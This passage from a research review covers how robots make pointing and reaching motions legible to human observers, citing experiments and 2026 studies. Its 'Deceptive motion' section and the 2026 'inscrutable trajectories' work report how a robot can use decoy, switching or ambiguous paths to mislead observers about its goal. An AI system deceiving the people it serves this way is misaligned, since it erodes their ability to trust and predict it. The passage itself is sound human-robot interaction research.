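Robots and virtual characters can also learn to point from recordings of people. In work first presented at a 2022 workshop, Deichler and colleagues trained a simulated figure by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. The figure earned rewards for moving like the recorded actor and for lining up its forearm with the target.

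Deichler and colleagues tested it on 12 new targets by measuring the same alignment, without human observers. The best version came within roughly 10 degrees of perfect alignment. This tested only aim, and they planned to test later whether people could tell closely spaced targets apart.

The same group did test people in *Learning to Generate Pointing Gestures in Situated Embodied Conversational Agents*, a 2023 journal paper. In virtual reality, 39 participants watched a life-sized character point at one of three balls and then chose the ball they thought it meant. They chose correctly 95.5% of the time with the best learned gestures, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. When the character replayed the recorded human gesture whose target had been closest to the ball, participants were right 85.6% of the time.

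Whether people faced the character or stood beside it made no significant difference to how well they did in this test. They could turn their heads and see the scene in depth, which may have removed some of the ambiguity that the flat pictures of HERB had.

The best gestures came from a system that had no model of the observer and ignored the other balls. Those balls were 20 to 40 cm from the target, well beyond the margin within which Alikhani and colleagues found that people hesitate. With that much space between objects, a robot may only need to aim accurately. Pointing is harder on a crowded table, where none of these studies compared a well-aimed learned gesture with one chosen for its legibility.

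## How pointing relates to legible and deceptive motion

The pointing model scores a single pose, but for reaching movements Dragan and Srinivasa score the whole path, written ξ. The score is how probable the observer finds the true goal at each moment t, averaged over the total time T with more weight on the early moments:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ Pr(G | ξ up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

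The weight f(t) decreases linearly to zero, so the first half of the reach gets three quarters of the total weight. If the observer gives the true goal a probability of 50% during the first half and 90% during the second, the path's score is 0.60, compared with an unweighted average of 0.70.

### Effort as evidence

The observer's probability for each object comes from Bayes' rule, as in the pointing model. When the hand has got as far as position Q, the formula is:

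Pr(G | path from S to Q) ∝ e^(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / e^(−V_G(S)) × Pr(G)

V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to object G, and V_G(S) is the same for the starting position. The cost of the path so far is identical whichever object the robot wants, so it cancels, just as the distance moved cancels in the pointing model. That leaves:

Pr(G | path from S to Q) ∝ e^(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × Pr(G)

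In the motion model, an object becomes more probable if the hand's movement has shortened the rest of the trip to it. A swing to the right lengthens the trip to an object on the left, so the observer considers that object less likely. A finished pointing gesture leaves no trip to make, so the pointing model's formula keeps only the ray scores. An inefficient movement is therefore evidence about the goal only in the motion model.

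In an invented example, the hand starts at 0 across and 0 forward, the goal is at 1 across and 2 forward, and the other object is at −1 across and 2 forward. Dragan and Srinivasa measure cost as half the squared speed, added up over time. For a straight move lasting one unit of time, the cost is half the squared distance, or 2.5 from the start to either object.

| Hand's position part of the way | Remaining cost, goal | Remaining cost, other object | Probability of the goal | Cost of the whole path to the goal |
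|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 across, 1 forward (direct path) | 0.63 | 1.63 | 73% | 1.25 |
| 1 across, 1 forward | 0.50 | 2.50 | 88% | 1.50 |
| 2 across, 1 forward | 1.00 | 5.00 | 98% | 3.50 |
| 3 across, 1 forward | 2.50 | 8.50 | 99.8% | 7.50 |

In the last row, the hand is no closer to the goal than when it started, yet the model assigns the goal a probability of nearly 1. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that with two goals and this cost function, swinging the hand further out always raises the score.

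Turning a pointing finger away from the other object doesn't have the same runaway effect, because fewer rays soon hit the goal too. With two objects, the pointing score also cannot exceed 0.731, while the motion model can get arbitrarily close to certainty.

Exaggerating a reach doesn't always make it more legible. If the goal stands between two other objects, swinging away from one takes the hand towards the other, so the most legible path is the direct one. Similarly, a pointing robot can't angle its finger away from one neighbour without angling it towards the other, but it can still move its hand closer to the goal, so that fewer rays reach the neighbours.

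### How far exaggeration can go

To stop the runaway effect, Dragan and Srinivasa use a trust region that caps the path's cost at β. In the table above, a cap of 2 would allow only the first two paths.

The researchers tested seven versions of a path that a simulated robot took towards one of two goals. One was the direct path, and the other six had caps that doubled from 10 to 320. Each participant watched a slow video of one path and stopped it when they felt confident they knew the goal. Right answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero. The researchers kept 297 responses from 320 recruits.

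The cap had a clear effect (F(6,290) = 12.57, p < .001). Every path with a cap of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the direct path, and the average score peaked at a cap of 40. Above 40, the score levelled off without a significant drop, although the researchers had expected it to fall. With the loosest cap, people either guessed near the start or waited until the end, so the scores didn't reflect any confusion in between.

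In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path and then had to choose which of two goals the robot was heading for. Their confidence, scored as negative if they chose wrong, was higher with a cap of 40 than with the direct path or a cap of 320 (F(2,84) = 3.64, p = .03). The paper gives a pairwise comparison, t(57) = 2.43, with a p-value of 0.45, probably a misprint for 0.045. People who saw the most exaggerated path were much more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither goal (t(57) = 5.7, p < .001).

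The observer model cannot represent that last belief, because it divides all the probability among the candidates. The pointing model has the same limitation. If a robot turned its finger so far that it pointed at empty table, people might decide that it meant neither bottle, but the formula would still divide all the probability between the two.

### Deceptive motion

A robot that can predict what people will infer can also mislead them. In July 2014, a month before the pointing paper, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa presented *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, which describes a method for reaches that conceal their goal. The method keeps the observer model but changes what the robot optimizes. The longer journal version, *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), reports seven studies, including one on repeated deception.

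They first asked six people to draw deceptive paths for a simple character on a screen. Most drawings followed one of a few strategies, and the researchers wrote an objective for each of the three below.

| Strategy | What the robot optimizes along the path | Share of people's drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Makes a chosen wrong object as probable as possible | 67% |
| Switching | Makes first one object and then the other as probable as possible, in turn | 14% |
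| Ambiguous | Keeps the probabilities of the two objects as close as possible | about 5% |

With two objects, the probabilities add up to one, so the decoy strategy also makes the true goal as improbable as possible. The deceptive objective is then the opposite of the legible one, except that it gives every moment equal weight. With more objects, the robot also has to choose which wrong one to suggest.

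The researchers showed each person part of one path and asked where the character was going. They recruited 360 people and kept data from 313. The strategies differed strongly in how well they deceived people (F(2,310) = 77.98, p < .0001). The decoy was the most deceptive, followed by the ambiguous path and then switching. The model had correctly predicted that the decoy would be the most deceptive, but it underestimated how deceptive the ambiguous path would be. Many people were sure that the character was heading for one object when it was going straight up the middle.

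The decoy strategy also worked when a two-armed robot used it with its right arm. Among 120 people, the deceptive reach misled far more than the direct one did (F(1,117) = 150.81, p < .0001). Some people it fooled explained that the first part of the movement would have been inefficient for reaching the other bottle. These explanations match the observer model's account of how people reason, and they support treating wasted effort as evidence about the robot's goal.

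Being fooled also affected what people thought of the robot. Twelve people played a game in which they had to work out which of two bottles the robot was about to take and grab it first. The robot reached directly for its bottle in two practice rounds, then moved as if to take the other one. Seven players thought it had deceived them on purpose, two thought a programmer had designed the movement, and three thought the arm had to move that way.

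The players came to trust the robot less (t(11) = −3.42, p < .01) and rated it a better adversary (t(11) = 4.60, p < .001). The study had no comparison group that lost to a robot that reached without deceiving them, so losing may account for some of the change.

A decoy should work less well once people expect it. If a robot always signals the wrong one of two bottles, people can choose the other, so they learn as much as they would from an honest robot. Dragan and colleagues treated this as a zero-sum game. The robot's best policy in this game is to signal truthfully half the time, at random, because people then learn nothing from its signal.

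An experiment compared three robot policies over six rounds, with data kept from 51 of 60 participants. One group always saw a decoy and another always saw an ambiguous path. The third group saw a decoy in the first round, then a mix of decoys and legible paths.

In the first round, the decoy fooled everyone who saw it, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, the decoy fooled fewer people when it was used every time, and the ambiguous path was significantly more deceptive (F(1,39) = 7.74, p < .01). The mixture fooled people most often overall. However, the experiment had only six rounds, and the mixture used the decoy in four of them, which may have inflated its result.

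Dragan and colleagues studied deceptive movement, not deceptive pointing. A still pose leaves much less room for strategy. Unlike a pointing hand, a deceptive reach must eventually arrive at the true goal, so the robot has to mislead people early and turn back late. With two bottles, the pose that makes the goal least probable is the one that most clearly indicates the other bottle, so the deceptive counterpart of legible pointing is pointing at the wrong object. The pose can also be ambiguous, if both bottles get equal ray scores, but the robot can't switch between indicating one bottle and the other, because that takes time.

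A pointing gesture is a movement before it is a still pose. Lúčny and colleagues had people guess the target of a robot's hand partway through its movement. The motion score could apply to this stage if the robot treated the final pose for each object as a possible destination. The robot could then choose a path that reveals the target early and a final pose that makes it clear.

### Planning for the observer's viewpoint

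The pointing experiments showed that a pose can be clear from one side and confusing from the other, and legible motion has the same weakness. If a robot swings its arm to the right to indicate the bottle on the right, someone facing it sees the swing easily, but someone beside it may barely notice it.

*Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) deals with this by having the robot project its path and the candidate objects onto the flat image that the observer sees, then compute the cost and the probabilities in that image. From the side, the further bottle appears higher in the image than the nearer one, so a robot reaching for the further bottle exaggerates upwards instead of to the right.

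They also modelled what the observer infers while an obstacle hides the robot. Exaggeration has no effect when the observer can't see it, so the planned path exaggerates where it is visible and runs straight behind the obstacle.

In each experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues compared their path with one that assumed an observer who could see everything. For the simple simulated robot, the two paths had the same cost and duration, so extra effort couldn't explain any advantage of their path.

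| Test | Responses | Result in favour of the new path |
|---|---|---|
| Simple robot passing behind an obstacle | 94 | t(92) = 2.648, p = .010 |
| Simple robot seen from the side | 196 | t(194) = 2.06, p = .040 |
| Simulated robot arm, two viewpoints | 278 | F(1,274) = 43.17, p < .001 |

For the arm, people guessed the goal correctly 44% of the time with the new path and 20% with the old one. That is a large gain, but if they were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's pictures, random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The old path was misleading from those viewpoints, and the new one was much less misleading but still didn't make the goal clear. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that the robot may also need to use its head and torso.

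The side view also made a higher position look further away, so people thought the simple robot was changing its mind when it came down to reach its goal. Pointing would avoid this problem because the hand can stay where it is clearest.

Nobody appears to have published a version of the legibility score for pointing that accounts for the observer's viewpoint. Hiramatsu, Yagi and colleagues (2003), in *The Robot Gesture Generation Approach Based on Appearance from the User Viewpoint*, had already planned gestures according to how they look to the user, but they aimed to make a robot's gestures look human despite the differences between robot and human arms, not to show which of several objects the robot means.

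One could adapt the pointing model by borrowing from the method for motion. The robot would project the finger, its rays and the objects onto the observer's image, then count the rays that appear to hit each object. To an observer at the side, a ray that passes well behind a bottle might still appear to hit it, so the bottle would get a higher score. This would capture the confusion that the present model misses, but someone would need to test whether people interpret pointing as if they were looking at a flat image when they can see the scene in depth.

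### Motion research in 2026

The motion model is still in use, and some of the latest work applies it to robots whose observers see different parts of the path. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) plan paths that reveal the goal to friendly observers and conceal it from hostile ones. Each observer has a region they can see and a number from −1 to 1 that represents how strongly the robot should hide its goal from them or reveal it. The robot can show a hostile observer a decoy or stay out of that observer's sight.

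In one scene, the path passed through the friendly observer's region and avoided the hostile observer's. Compared with a straight path, this raised the friendly observer's legibility score from 0.438 to 0.540 and lowered the hostile observer's to zero. The zero is partly a convention, because an observer who sees nothing can still guess.

In another scene, the hostile observer could see everything the friendly one could. The friendly observer's score fell from 0.431 to 0.390 because the decoy misled both. A pointing robot in a room full of people would face the same limit unless they stood in places where its pose looked different. Yammanuru and colleagues tested their planner only on modelled observers, so these scores don't measure how often real people would guess correctly.

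Legible motion can also show people what the robot thinks they want. In shared autonomy, someone steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers their goal and helps. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made the robot's help reveal which object it had inferred. At each step, the robot favours movements that are much more probable for that object than for its closest competitor.

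Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two objects close together. Halfway through, they correctly identified the object the robot had inferred in 54% of trials with ordinary help, 96% with moderately legible help and 99% with the most legible help. Some found the most legible help too assertive, even though the movement was clear.

Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible help reduced their joystick effort by 27% (p = .004) but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds (p < .001). Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. They warn that the robot's wrong belief could be harder for the user to ignore, although legible movement might help the user notice the mistake sooner.

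In a hallway, a robot's destination may be the wrong thing to communicate. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people repeatedly walk past a robot in a hallway 2 metres wide. Sometimes the robot signalled which end of the hallway it was heading for, and sometimes which side it would pass on.

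Signalling the destination hardly helped, since anyone could see which way the robot was going. With this signal, the robot and the person were on course to pass at a comfortable distance an average of only 0.08 seconds before they were closest. The average was 0.28 seconds when the robot didn't signal at all, and 1.63 seconds with the best method for signalling the passing side. That method also adapted to the side the person seemed to prefer, so some of the benefit may have come from the robot getting out of the way.

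A second group of 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They still changed speed less abruptly with the best signalling method than with none (p < .05), but their ratings of the robot didn't differ significantly. Legible motion may therefore help people even when they hardly notice it.

Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by a number that divides the cost in the observer model, so a more distracted person distinguishes less sharply between the robot's possible goals. This number is the inverse of the constant k, which is missing from the pointing formula. With three or more objects on the table, the best pose can depend on k, so a robot might need to point differently for someone who is paying less attention.
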